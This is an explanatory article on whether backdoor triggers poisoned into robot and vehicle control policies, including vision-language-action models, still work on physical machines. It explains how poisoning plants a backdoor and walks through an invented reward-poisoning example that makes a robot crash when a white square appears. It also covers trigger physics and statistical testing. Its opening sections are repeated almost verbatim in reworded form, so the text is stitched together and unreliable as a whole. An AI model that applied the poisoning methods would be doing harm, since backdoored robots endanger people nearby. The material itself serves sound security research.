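# Whether backdoor triggers in control policies still work on physical robots and vehicles

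## Control policies, backdoors and simulators

A control policy is a learned function that turns sensor readings into commands for a robot or vehicle. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in the policy during training, and it stays dormant until a particular cue, the trigger, appears. The trigger might be a printed patch on the floor, a cup on a table or a pair of traffic cones. Researchers have built backdoored policies since 2019, mostly in video games and simulators, where the trigger is a few numbers written into the policy's input. On a physical machine, the trigger has to be an object that a camera or laser scanner can detect in varying light and from different angles. Whether backdoors still work under those conditions matters to anyone whose robot relies on a policy, dataset or simulator that somebody else made.

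### What a control policy computes

A robot observes the state of the world around it, s, only through its sensors. They produce an observation, z = O(s), where O stands for everything the camera, the scanner and the electronics do to turn the state into data. The policy, π, is usually a neural network that takes the observation and returns an action, a = π(z). The motors carry out the action, the state changes, and the cycle repeats, often many times a second. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot whose policy takes in an 84-by-84-pixel camera image and 36 laser distance readings and returns driving commands.

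Unlike an image classifier's labels, a control policy's actions affect its next input. A policy that steers slightly wrong gets a slightly different view and has to choose its next action from that view.

There are two common ways to train a control policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts by trial and error and receives a numerical reward after each step. The algorithm then adjusts the network to raise the expected total E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Imitation learning requires no reward function. People drive the vehicle or guide the robot arm and record the sensor data and their commands, and training fits the network to return the recorded command for each recorded observation. Vision-language-action models, large models that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions,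 learn mostly by imitation. An attacker can therefore tamper with observations and rewards in reinforcement learning, and with recorded demonstrations in imitation learning.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

The basic method comes from image classification. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, added altered pictures with wrong labels to a training set. One of their networks learned to misread a stop sign whenever it had a yellow Post-it note on it, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. They explain the attack by imagining two networks side by side, one that classifies pictures normally and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that changes the first network's answer when the second detects the trigger. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user fixes the architecture. But a single network can perform both functions, and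 training on the altered pictures produces the weights to do so.

The same method works on a policy. In an invented example, loosely modelled on the "Intersection" task in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled robot has to cross a junction without hitting another robot. It can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. Training runs for 200,000 steps, and the attacker alters 1,000 of them. In each of these, the attacker pastes a white square into the camera image and overwrites the reward with +1 if the robot accelerates and −1 otherwise. The altered steps come from all over the task, including some where the junction is empty and some where the other robot is right in front.

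In the 199,000 ordinary steps, accelerating earns a reward when the way is clear and causes a collision when it isn't. In the 1,000 altered steps, accelerating is always rewarded. Only the white square distinguishes the two groups, so the training algorithm can collect nearly all the available reward by keeping the ordinary crossing skill and adding a rule to accelerate when the square appears. After training, the robot brakes for traffic normally, but when a white square is in view it drives into the other robot. Rathbun and colleagues achieve the same result without changing the rewards. With imitation learning, the attacker would change the recorded command to "accelerate" in the 1,000 altered frames, and the network would learn the same association.

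### Triggers and adversarial patches

Backdoor triggers differ from adversarial patches, though people often confuse them because both can be a printed square of paper that makes a robot misbehave. An adversarial patch exploits a policy that nobody has tampered with. The attacker searches for a pattern that pushes the finished network towards a bad action, then prints it. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports such an attack on a toy robot that navigates by camera, which worked despite printing inaccuracies and changes of viewing angle. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training but can choose almost any trigger.

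A simple test for a backdoor is to show the trigger object to a policy trained without poisoning. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) includes this in its definition, requiring that the trigger leave a normally trained policy's performance roughly unchanged. If the clean policy also fails, the object is exploiting an ordinary weakness or is simply in the way.

Success with printed patches on robots shows that a small pattern seen through a camera can change a policy's actions, but not that a policy with a backdoor learned from squares pasted into training images will respond to a real square.

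## Control policies, backdoors and simulators

A control policy is a learned function that turns sensor readings into commands for a robot or vehicle. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in the policy during training and that stays dormant until a cue, called the trigger, appears. The trigger might be a printed patch on the floor, a cup on a table or a pair of traffic cones. Researchers have built backdoored policies since 2019, mostly in video games and simulators, where the trigger is a few numbers that they write into the policy's input. On a physical machine, the trigger has to be an object that a camera or laser scanner can detect in whatever light and from whatever angle the machine encounters it. Whether backdoors still work under those conditions matters to anyone whose robot relies on a policy, dataset or simulator that someone else made.

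### What a control policy computes

A robot perceives the state of the world around it, s, only through its sensors, which produce an observation, z = O(s), where O stands for everything the camera, scanner and electronics do to produce it. The policy, π, usually a neural network, takes the observation and returns an action, a = π(z). The motors carry out the action, the state changes, and the cycle repeats, often many times a second. For example, *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot whose policy takes in an 84-by-84-pixel camera image and 36 laser distance readings and returns driving commands.

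Because of this cycle, a policy's mistakes change its later inputs. A policy that steers slightly wrong gets a slightly different view and has to act on it, whereas an image classifier gets the same next photograph whether or not it mislabels the current one.

The two common ways to train a control policy are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts by trial and error and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected total E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In imitation learning, people drive the vehicle or guide the robot arm and record the sensor data and their commands. Training then fits the network to return the recorded command for each recorded observation, so nobody has to write a reward.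 Vision-language-action models, large models that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions, learn mostly by imitation. An attacker can tamper with observations and rewards in reinforcement learning, and with the recorded demonstrations in imitation learning.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

The basic backdoor method comes from image classification. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) mixed altered pictures with wrong labels into a training set. One of their networks learned to misread a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. They explain the attack by imagining two networks side by side. One does the ordinary task, the other only detects the trigger, and a final layer changes the output when the trigger is present. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user fixes the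 architecture. But a single network can perform both functions, and training on the altered pictures finds weights that do so.

The same thing works for a policy. In an invented example, loosely modelled on the "Intersection" task in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled robot has to cross a junction without hitting another robot. Its three commands are brake, hold speed and accelerate. Training runs for 200,000 steps, and the attacker alters 1,000 of them by pasting a white square into the camera image and overwriting the reward with +1 if the robot accelerates and −1 otherwise. The altered steps come from all over the task, some with the junction empty and some with the other robot right in front.

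In the 199,000 ordinary steps, accelerating earns a reward when the way is clear and causes a collision when it isn't. In the 1,000 altered steps, it always earns a reward. Only the white square distinguishes the two groups, so the training algorithm can collect nearly all the available reward by keeping the ordinary crossing skill and adding a rule to accelerate when the square appears. The trained robot brakes for traffic as it should unless a white square is in view, in which case it drives into the other robot. Rathbun and colleagues built an attack that achieves the same result without changing the rewards. With imitation learning, the attacker would change the recorded command to "accelerate" in the altered frames, and the network would learn the same association.

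### Triggers and adversarial patches

Backdoor triggers and adversarial patches can both be printed squares of paper that make a robot misbehave, but only a backdoor requires tampering with the policy. To make an adversarial patch, the attacker searches for a pattern that pushes an already trained network towards a bad action, then prints it. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a toy robot that navigates by camera, and the attack worked despite printing inaccuracies and changes of viewing angle. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". A backdoor attacker needs access to the training, but can choose what the trigger looks like.

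One way to tell a backdoor from an ordinary weakness is to show the same object to a policy trained without poisoning. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) includes this condition in its definition, which requires that the trigger leave a normally trained policy's performance about the same. If the clean policy also fails, the cause is an ordinary weakness or the object being in the way.

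The patch experiments show that a small printed pattern viewed through a camera can change a policy's actions, but they do not test whether a backdoor trained with squares pasted into images also responds to a real square.

### Measuring a backdoor

The poisoning rate is the share of training data or training steps that the attacker has altered, which is 0.5% in the invented case. The clean success rate is the share of trials without the trigger in which the policy completes its proper task. The attacker has to keep this rate high, or the owner will reject the policy before any trigger appears. The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the policy does what the attacker intended.

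The success rates reported in *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) and by Huang and colleagues are not directly comparable because they count different things. *SleeperNets* records an episode without the trigger, adds the trigger to every observation in it, and computes how likely the policy is to choose the target action. This gives a rate over time steps, and the triggered actions never affect what the policy observes next. Huang and colleagues count whole trials in which the physical robot carries out the target behaviour after the trigger has come into view.

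An attack's success rate over time steps can differ greatly from its success rate over whole trials. Suppose the white square stays in view for 40 steps and the robot accelerates in 30 of them. The success rate over time steps is 75%, but if the ten misses fall just before the junction, the robot may brake in time, and the trial counts as a failure for the attacker.

### Why simulators, and what they leave out

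Developers train policies in simulators because reinforcement learning explores through random actions, which can be dangerous on hardware, and often needs hundreds of thousands or millions of samples. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, note that collecting these samples on a robot could take thousands of hours. Modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel, according to Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. Running the resulting policy on hardware is called sim-to-real transfer, and the differences between the simulator and the real world are called the reality gap.

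Some of those differences are in the images. Simple renderers leave out lens flare, colour fringing and the distortion that a rolling shutter produces on a moving camera. Real sensor noise changes with light, motion and temperature, while many simulators add random noise of constant strength. Other differences are in the dynamics, because real joints flex, friction varies, and a low battery gives the motors less torque. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, rates these dynamic gaps as harder to eliminate than errors in a robot's geometry or calibration. Timing differs too, since real motors lag behind their commands and messages between components arrive late. The textbook *Physical AI* (2026) lists a correct plan carried out at the wrong place or time as a typical symptom of a gap in observation, and says that the control cycle amplifies gaps of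 any kind.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between how well a given policy performs in simulation and on hardware. A policy can perform well on hardware despite a large reality gap if it tolerates the differences between the simulator and the real machine. In a backdoored policy, the proper task and the planted behaviour each have their own performance gap. The owner tests the proper task on the real machine, adjusts the simulator and trains again, but nobody does this for the trigger unless the attacker has a similar robot to practise on. A high success rate on hardware without the trigger is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor works there too.

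Domain randomization varies textures, lighting, camera position, physics or noise during simulated training so that the policy also works in the real world. Tobin and colleagues suggest that with enough variety, the model may process the real world as one more variation. The effect on a backdoor trigger is debatable.

### Three attacks that stayed in simulation

Later hardware experiments use three earlier attacks as baselines. *TrojDRL* was the first backdoor attack on reinforcement learning. Much like the invented example, it gives a fixed bonus for the target action and a fixed penalty for any other. Kiourti and colleagues altered as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. In the Atari game Breakout, their backdoored player lost a life after about 24 consecutive triggered frames on average, compared with 723 for a normal player shown the same trigger.

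*BadRL*, by Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), poisons only the moments when the target action would most harm the player, which amounts to at most about 0.003% of training steps. *SleeperNets*, by Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, changes selected observations after an episode ends and scales the rewards to what the policy earned later in that episode. They proved that fixed bonuses like TrojDRL's fail in some tasks, and reported that SleeperNets had a 100% attack success rate over time steps in all six of their simulated environments.

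Those are strong results, but look at what the triggers were. TrojDRL's was a patch in the upper left corner of the game frame. SleeperNets used a checkerboard six pixels wide at the top of every frame, including in its two simulated driving tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, give the general form for an observation that is a list of numbers:

s′ⱼ = vⱼ for the entries j that the attacker has chosen, and s′ⱼ = sⱼ for all the others.

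The attacker overwrites only a few entries of the observation with fixed values, after the sensor has produced it. If δ is this overwriting, the policy receives δ(O(s)). A physical object is already in the scene when the sensor takes its reading, so the policy receives O(s with the object in it), which is not guaranteed to resemble δ(O(s)).

A checkerboard that covers the same pixels while the car turns behaves like a sticker on the lens. A mark on the road would move across the image, grow as the car approached and change shape with the viewing angle. BadRL's trigger is even less like a printed object, because BadRL tunes the pattern to the observations under attack and chooses when to show it. In Breakout, the trigger appeared in about 0.5% of frames during testing, whereas a physical object such as a traffic cone can't be switched on for single frames.

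The robot task in *SleeperNets* comes closest to a physical trigger. The simulated robot has 16 readings of its distance to vases, and the trigger sets four of them to 1, as if vases stood directly in front, behind, to the left and to the right. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea chose this combination because it can never occur naturally in the simulated world, which contains only one vase. Their theory assumes that triggered observations never occur naturally, and Cui and colleagues make a similar assumption in their feasibility theorem. That condition is easy to arrange in a simulator. In a real room, someone could set out four vases, but the distances would change as soon as the robot moved, and the scanner would add errors. These experiments did not have to test how close the readings must be to the trained values to activate the backdoor.

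An attacker also has less control over the rest of the input on a physical robot. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier attacks mostly ran on Atari-style games or simplified control tasks, where the attacker can manipulate the whole observation. On their TurtleBot3, a printed patch changes the camera image but not the laser readings, so the policy receives the same patch with a different set of distances on every approach.

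## What it means for a trigger to survive

"Survives" can describe different results. A trigger might work on edited photographs but fail as a printed sheet, or make a robot hesitate without making it do what the attacker wanted. Comparing hardware experiments requires knowing what changed between training and testing, and what counted as a successful trial.

### A function in training, an object in the room

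For their TurtleBot3 policy, Huang, Ye and colleagues define the training trigger as a function on the camera image:

x̃ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

Here x is the 84-by-84-pixel camera image, p is the patch, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask M is 1 inside the patch, a block of 16 by 16 pixels near the bottom of the image, and 0 elsewhere. The team varied the patch's brightness and covered parts of it at random, but never changed its position or size.

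A printed patch goes through more steps before it reaches the same network. Light from the room reflects off the paper and passes through a lens onto a sensor, which records 640 by 480 pixels. Software then shrinks the frame. If the software squeezes the whole frame into a square, a patch that covers 120 by 120 camera pixels ends up as about 16 by 21. Unlike the training block, the patch moves and grows in the image, and a chair leg may hide part of it.

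Physical realization means replacing a trigger defined in pixels or simulator state with a real object. The trigger survives if the real observation, O(s with the object in it), is close enough to the overwritten training observation, δ(O(s)), to set off the planted behaviour.

A backdoor survives a change of conditions if, under the new conditions, the trigger object still raises the probability of the attacker's outcome by more than it would with an unpoisoned policy.

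### Four claims under one name

At least four claims go by the name of survival or transfer, and each involves a different change.

| Claim | How the policy learned the trigger | Where the trigger has to work | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to object | Pixels pasted into recorded images | A real object in front of the camera | How the trigger enters the observation |
| Simulator to robot | Simulated training | A physical machine | Sensors, scenery and dynamics, and usually the trigger too |
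| Object to object | Real demonstrations with the real object in view | The same kind of robot and object | Position, light and timing in each new trial |
| Retention | Any of these ways | The same setting, after further training on clean real data | The network's weights |

These differences explain why two early studies of image classifiers seem to contradict each other. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), Li, Zhai and colleagues found that a trigger with a fixed appearance and position loses much of its effect when either one changes, and concluded that such attacks are far weaker in the physical world. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports success rates above 90% for six of seven real objects in face recognition. But that study used photographs of real objects for both training and testing, so it tested object-to-object survival.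 The warning from Li, Zhai and colleagues applies to triggers whose appearance or position changes after training.

An experiment can also combine several changes. Rathbun and colleagues trained in a simulator with a plus-shaped object in the depth images, then hung a foam cross in front of a real robot. Huang, Ye and colleagues pasted their patch into a simulator's camera images, so using a printed patch with a real robot changed both the form of the trigger and the environment. If such an attack fails, the failure alone isn't enough to identify which change caused it.

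Object-to-object survival is the weakest test of transfer. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) poisoned five of about 50 demonstrations, using common workshop objects as triggers, and the attacks worked in 8 to 10 of 10 trials. One of their arms sorts grey screws from black ones. A policy that can learn this from a few dozen demonstrations can probably also learn to recognise another real object in the same images, so failure would have been more surprising. The test gets harder if the demonstrations come from one building and the robot works in another. Object-to-object attacks may still be the most practical threat of the four, because the attacker needs no simulator and only has to get a few poisoned demonstrations into a dataset that somebody else will use.

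Retention doesn't have to involve a sensor. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that a backdoor in a vision-language-action model kept 85% of its success rate after 5,000 steps of clean training. This is evidence that the weights still encode the backdoor, but only weak evidence about whether a camera would pick up the trigger.

### Three stages of success

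For an attack to succeed on a machine, the trigger has to show up recognisably in the observation (D), the policy's command has to change as the attacker intended (C), and the attacker's outcome has to occur (Y). With the object in the scene, the probability that all three happen is

P(D, C, Y) = P(D) × P(C | D) × P(Y | D, C).

If the three factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the attack succeeds in about half the trials. Safety engineers break down the probability of an accident in a similar way. *The missing link* (2021) presents a method for arguing that a car's perception is safe. The method multiplies the chance of meeting a hazardous situation by the chance of a perception error in that situation and the chance that the error leads to a crash.

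The factors can differ widely. Huang, Chen and colleagues trained simulated arms to pick up a trigger object and put it where the attacker chose, and recorded how far each of 500 triggered episodes got. They compared their attack with two earlier ones, GoBA and BackdoorVLA-VT. With all three, the arm nearly always moved to within 8 centimetres of the trigger, so D and C were close to certain, at least for the first movement. The attacks were about equal by that measure, but GoBA completed the whole task in only 7.6% of episodes and BackdoorVLA-VT in 14.8%, compared with 86.4% for the new attack. GoBA mostly failed between lifting the object and releasing it, and BackdoorVLA-VT between releasing it and leaving it stably in place.

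The target success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the robot completes the attacker's whole task, covers all three stages, while a success rate over images covers at most the first two. The rate of failure at the proper task is a poor substitute, because a robot can fail in many ways that don't help the attacker. In Huang, Chen and colleagues' trials on a physical arm, the trigger made the arm fail its proper task in 72 of 80 trials, but the arm completed the attacker's task in only 46.

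### From frames to outcomes

Suppose a backdoored driving policy responds to the trigger in 60% of recorded images, and the trigger stays in view for ten frames on the road. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one response would be 1 − 0.4¹⁰, about 99.99%. The chance of a response in all ten frames would be 0.6¹⁰, about 0.6%.

How many times a trigger must work depends on the machine. One triggered response is enough if it starts an action the machine will then finish. Making a car drift out of its lane may take the wrong steering command for many frames in a row, because each correct command in between steers it back.

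Both extremes occur in production cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, showed a road sign to four parked cars for one to three seconds, hid it, and waited up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four still had the sign in memory. In such a car, a single detection is enough to register a sign, so an attack that fools the detector in half of the frames could always insert a false sign but never hide a real one. The paper studied adversarial patches rather than backdoors, but the same reasoning applies to both.

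Real frames aren't independent, though, because a camera that takes 20 or 30 pictures a second records nearly the same scene each time, with the same glare on the same sheet of paper. According to *The missing link*, errors caused by rain or snow can count as independent between frames, but errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car recur in every frame.

Suppose the average response rate stays at 60%, but a response in one frame makes a response in the next 90% likely, which means that the chance of a response after a miss must be 15%. The probability of ten responses in a row is then about 23%, compared with 0.6% if the frames were independent, while the chance of at least one response falls to about 91%. If all ten frames succeed or fail together at the same average rate, both probabilities are 60%.

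*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of two-state model for missed detections in a simulated car following another vehicle. The longest gap between detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate, which stopped making a difference above roughly 75%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested stop-sign attacks on a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The best attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against the detector, yet no attack made the car run the sign at 25 to 35 miles per hour. The attacks were weak at the distances just before the car had to brake, so the tracker picked up the sign in time. The simulation dropped detections at random at the measured rates. This treats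 frames as independent and may understate how often long runs of misses occur. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the gap between fooling the detector and changing what the car does as a central reason for testing attacks on hardware with the whole system running.

A moving machine may not even capture ten frames that show the trigger, because if it turns in response to the first one, the trigger may leave its view.

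### Hard cases

An unfamiliar object can distract an unpoisoned policy. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put their trigger objects in front of unpoisoned models in simulation, the models failed at their proper tasks in 3.8% to 56% of episodes, depending on the model and the set of tasks. They never completed the attacker's task, however, so a specific multi-step outcome is much less likely to happen by accident. A simple outcome is weaker evidence that a trigger worked. One target behaviour on the TurtleBot3 is a full stop, and an unpoisoned robot might also stop in front of an unfamiliar sheet of paper.

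A robot may fail with the trigger present for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Without the trigger, Huang, Chen and colleagues' poisoned arm completed its proper task in 48 of 80 trials, a failure rate of 40%. With the trigger, the failure rate was 90%, an increase of about 50 percentage points. The hardware trials did not test an unpoisoned policy with the trigger cup on the table, so some of that increase may be due to ordinary distraction.

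A trigger that is visible for only a moment can have a lasting effect. Rathbun and colleagues' policies take the eight most recent depth images as input, so a trigger that appears in one image remains in the input for eight steps. Some vision-language-action models carry out several commands before they use a new observation. In the simulated tests by Huang, Chen and colleagues, two of the models carried out five commands per observation, so one triggered image could determine all five. Such a trial should count as a success if the attacker's outcome follows, even after the trigger is out of view. But experimenters should report how long the trigger was visible, so that readers can compare the result with one from a trial where it was visible throughout.

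### The controls a sound test needs

These cases call for two policies, trained identically except for the poison, and three scenes.

| | No object | Trigger object | Similar harmless object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean policy | How often the outcome occurs by itself | Whether the trigger object distracts or obstructs | Whether any new object does |
| Poisoned policy | Whether the policy still works normally | The attack success rate | Whether the backdoor responds to this object in particular |

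The harmless object might be a red cup if the trigger is a blue cup, or a blank sheet of the same size if the trigger is a printed patch. If the poisoned policy also responds to the blank sheet, it has learned to react to paper on the floor. The attacker may not mind, but the owner might discover the backdoor by accident.

Let a be the rate of the attacker's outcome in each cell. The part that the backdoor explains is

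(a with trigger − a without, poisoned policy) − (a with trigger − a without, clean policy).

On the physical arm, the poisoned policy failed at the task in 90% of trials with the cup and 40% without it, a difference of 50 points. The clean policy failed in 37.5% of trials without the cup. If the cup had raised that rate to 55% (an invented figure), ordinary distraction would account for 17.5 of the 50 points and the backdoor for the other 32.5.

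The 71.2% reported by Wang, Luo and colleagues overstates the effect of their patch because it isn't compared with the miss rate for an untouched stop sign. The figure is an average over nine distance bands, from 4 to 45 metres. The detector never found even an untouched sign beyond 20 metres, but misses at those distances still count towards the attack. Averaged the same way, the miss rate for the untouched sign is 66%, so the patch added about five percentage points.

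Published hardware tests rarely cover every combination of policy (backdoored or clean) and trigger (present or absent). Zhang and colleagues, for example, measured only the backdoored policy. Their trials without the trigger show that this policy still worked, but not how an arm running a clean policy would react to the trigger objects.

### What ten trials can show

Someone has to reset the scene after every hardware trial, so samples are small. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with k successes in n trials. With p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

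[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For a perfect score, the lower end of the interval simplifies to n/(n + z²). Ten successes in ten trials give 10/13.84, or about 72%, so an attack with a reported 100% success rate may actually fail a quarter of the time. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automated robot training, lists ten-trial intervals of 60% to 98% for nine successes and 49% to 94% for eight. The scores of 8, 9, 9 and 10 that Zhang and colleagues report for two arms and two tasks are therefore no reason to think one arm is easier to attack than the other. With five trials, the intervals are even wider, at 38% to 96% for four successes and 23% to 88% for three, so a drop from four to three after further training is very weak evidence of a real change.

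Twenty successes in 20 trials raise the lower bound to 83.2%, according to *Physical AI*, which uses a slightly stricter method. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, and *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, both estimate that measuring a mid-range rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials. Comparing two policies from matched starting positions is more efficient, but the survey estimates that detecting a 20-point difference still takes 57 matched pairs.

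A small sample can be enough to show that an effect exists. On one of Zhang and colleagues' arms, the colour-sorting policy worked in all ten trials without the trigger object and dropped the screw in all ten with it. If the object made no difference, the chance that all ten drops would occur in the ten triggered trials is 1 in 184,756. This is very strong evidence that the object changed the policy's behaviour. It doesn't show that the poisoning caused the change, because that would require the same trials on a clean policy.

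All these calculations assume independent trials, but *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated through a shared setup or operator. For example, ten runs in one afternoon under the same lamp are closer to one test of that lighting than to ten.

Researchers who test only one trained policy also learn little about how reliably the attack produces a working backdoor. In Rathbun and colleagues' simulated "Waiter" task, a version of SleeperNets had an average attack success rate of 74.5% over time steps, with a standard deviation of 49 points between training runs. The attack therefore worked almost perfectly in some runs and hardly at all in others, and a team that trained one policy and tested it on the robot could have reported either result.

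## Lighting, viewpoint, distance and sensor noise

The content of the poisoned training images largely determines how much variation in light, angle, distance and camera error a backdoor tolerates. Most measurements at several levels of these conditions come from models that label or locate objects in single images, so they apply only partly to control policies.

### From the object to the network's input

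A camera pixel records roughly k·E·ρ, where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects, E is the light falling on it and k is the exposure setting. An ordinary 8-bit image caps this value at 255. If the light halves, a printed white square and the floor around it both darken by half until the camera lengthens its exposure. A square pasted digitally into a training image at 255 stays at 255 however dark the floor is, so the network may learn a brightness or contrast that paper never reproduces. In strong light, every part of a printed trigger can reach 255, which erases any pattern on it. Lamps also tint the paper. In *BadDepth*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) printed a white patch, photographed it and used the photographed colour in their training images.

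The easiest way to work out how distance changes a trigger's size in the image is with a pinhole camera model, in which light passes through a single point. An object of width W that faces the camera at distance Z appears f·W/Z pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. For example, a camera that records 640 by 480 pixels with a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees has an f of about 554. Suppose the trigger is a square 20 centimetres wide and the software resizes the whole frame to 84 by 84 pixels, as in the earlier TurtleBot3 example.

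| Distance | Trigger width before resizing | Trigger size after resizing (width × height) | Share of the network's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 111 pixels | 14.5 × 19.4 pixels | 4.0% |
| 3 m | 37 pixels | 4.8 × 6.5 pixels | 0.44% |
| 5 m | 22 pixels | 2.9 × 3.9 pixels | 0.16% |

If training used a block of 16 by 16 pixels, this trigger has the right width at about 0.9 metres and the right height at about 1.2 metres, but never both at once.

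A flat trigger looks even narrower when seen at an angle. At 15 degrees to its surface, a sheet appears about a quarter of its full width. A sheet lying on the floor is even harder to see. For a camera 20 centimetres above the floor and facing straight ahead, the same square is about three pixels tall after resizing when its near edge is 1 metre away. At 3 metres it covers less than half a row of pixels, so the network receives at most a faint smudge.

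Motion blur depends on how fast the camera turns and how long the exposure lasts. When the camera turns at one radian (57 degrees) per second, a 1/50-second exposure smears everything near the centre of the frame by about 11 camera pixels. That is a tenth of the trigger's width at 1 metre and half its width at 5 metres.

Random sensor noise may matter less to a policy whose input is only 84 by 84 pixels. Each of those pixels covers about 44 camera pixels, and if the software averages them, independent noise shrinks by a factor of six to seven. Some resizing methods use only a few of the 44, which lets more noise through. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards the finest detail first, so a fine checkerboard may fade towards grey, while a plain coloured square loses little.

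Depth cameras measure distance instead of colour, so a flat printed patch barely registers and the trigger has to be a shape. The sensor may still return no reading where a surface is very dark, shiny or transparent, or along an edge that one of its two lenses cannot see. In cameras that compare two views, the error also grows with the square of the distance. With the same focal length, lenses 5 centimetres apart and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the depth error is about 1 centimetre at 1 metre and 23 centimetres at 5 metres. A foam shape hanging 10 centimetres in front of a wall would therefore stand out at 1 metre but could be lost in the noise at 5 metres.

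### The case against survival

The standard argument that triggers fail in the physical world comes from the 2021 image-classifier study by Li and colleagues. The trigger was a black-and-grey square, three pixels by three, in the bottom right corner of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Every poisoned image had the same square in the same place, so the network never had to learn to recognise it anywhere else.

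Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 images from 100% to below 50%. These images are 32 pixels wide, so three pixels is nearly a tenth of the width. Turning a robot with the pinhole camera above by about six degrees would shift a trigger by the same fraction of its view. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, but brightening them made little difference.

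Li and colleagues then altered whole images instead of the trigger alone. The attack success rate fell to about 1% when they mirrored the images, and to below 2% when they shrank them by four pixels and padded the edges at random. One attack with a symmetrical trigger still succeeded more than 95% of the time after mirroring, but it failed after shrinking. When the team randomly mirrored and shrank the poisoned images during training, the ordinary square attack's success rate returned to 100% under all of these changes. They also photographed a few printed images from near and far. The attack trained with these variations worked on all of the photographs and the standard one failed, but there were too few photographs to estimate a success rate.

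A tiny patch on a 32-pixel image is an extreme case, and the classifiers were old designs even then. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on DETR, a much larger and newer transformer-based object detector that takes 640-by-640-pixel images, and finds that position still matters a great deal. Across six kinds of attack, a fixed patch succeeded on average 94% of the time in the corner it occupied during training, and 21% of the time when the team moved it across the whole image.

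Their size test closely approximates a change in distance. A patch that covered 50 pixels during training worked in 87% of cases at that size, in about 70% at 100 pixels and in fewer than 10% at 10 pixels. An object shrinks from 50 to 10 pixels when it moves from 1 metre away to 5 metres. Together with the brightness result from CIFAR-10, this suggests that a trigger somewhat larger or brighter than in training often still works, but a smaller or fainter one doesn't.

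Liu and colleagues also trained a detector with pictures of a mug from many angles, pasted in at random sizes and positions. The attack success rate was 94% with the mug in the corner and 91% with it placed across the whole image. This is strong evidence against the claim that a backdoor must depend on one fixed position. However, the attack poisoned at least 30% of the training images, and the test used a digitally pasted mug rather than one recorded by a camera.

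Changes in weather and colour can also weaken a fixed trigger. The attack in *BadDepth* makes a car disappear from the distance map that a network estimates from an ordinary camera image. The paper measures the share of the car's pixels whose estimated distance stayed within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, so a low figure means a strong attack. For one of the four networks tested, a fixed patch left 17% of the pixels within that range. The figure rose to 58% when the patch moved elsewhere on the car, 47% when its colour changed by up to 10%, and 73% in simulated snow. For a network trained on varied triggers and simulated weather, it stayed between 16% and 20% under all these conditions. The changes were all edits to images, and snow drawn over a photograph only roughly approximates snow on a lens or on the trigger.

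### Everyday objects on faces

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a 2020 face-recognition study, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. The researchers photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs in all. They mislabelled photographs that showed one of the objects and made these a quarter of the training data, a far higher poisoning rate than in the simulator attacks described earlier.

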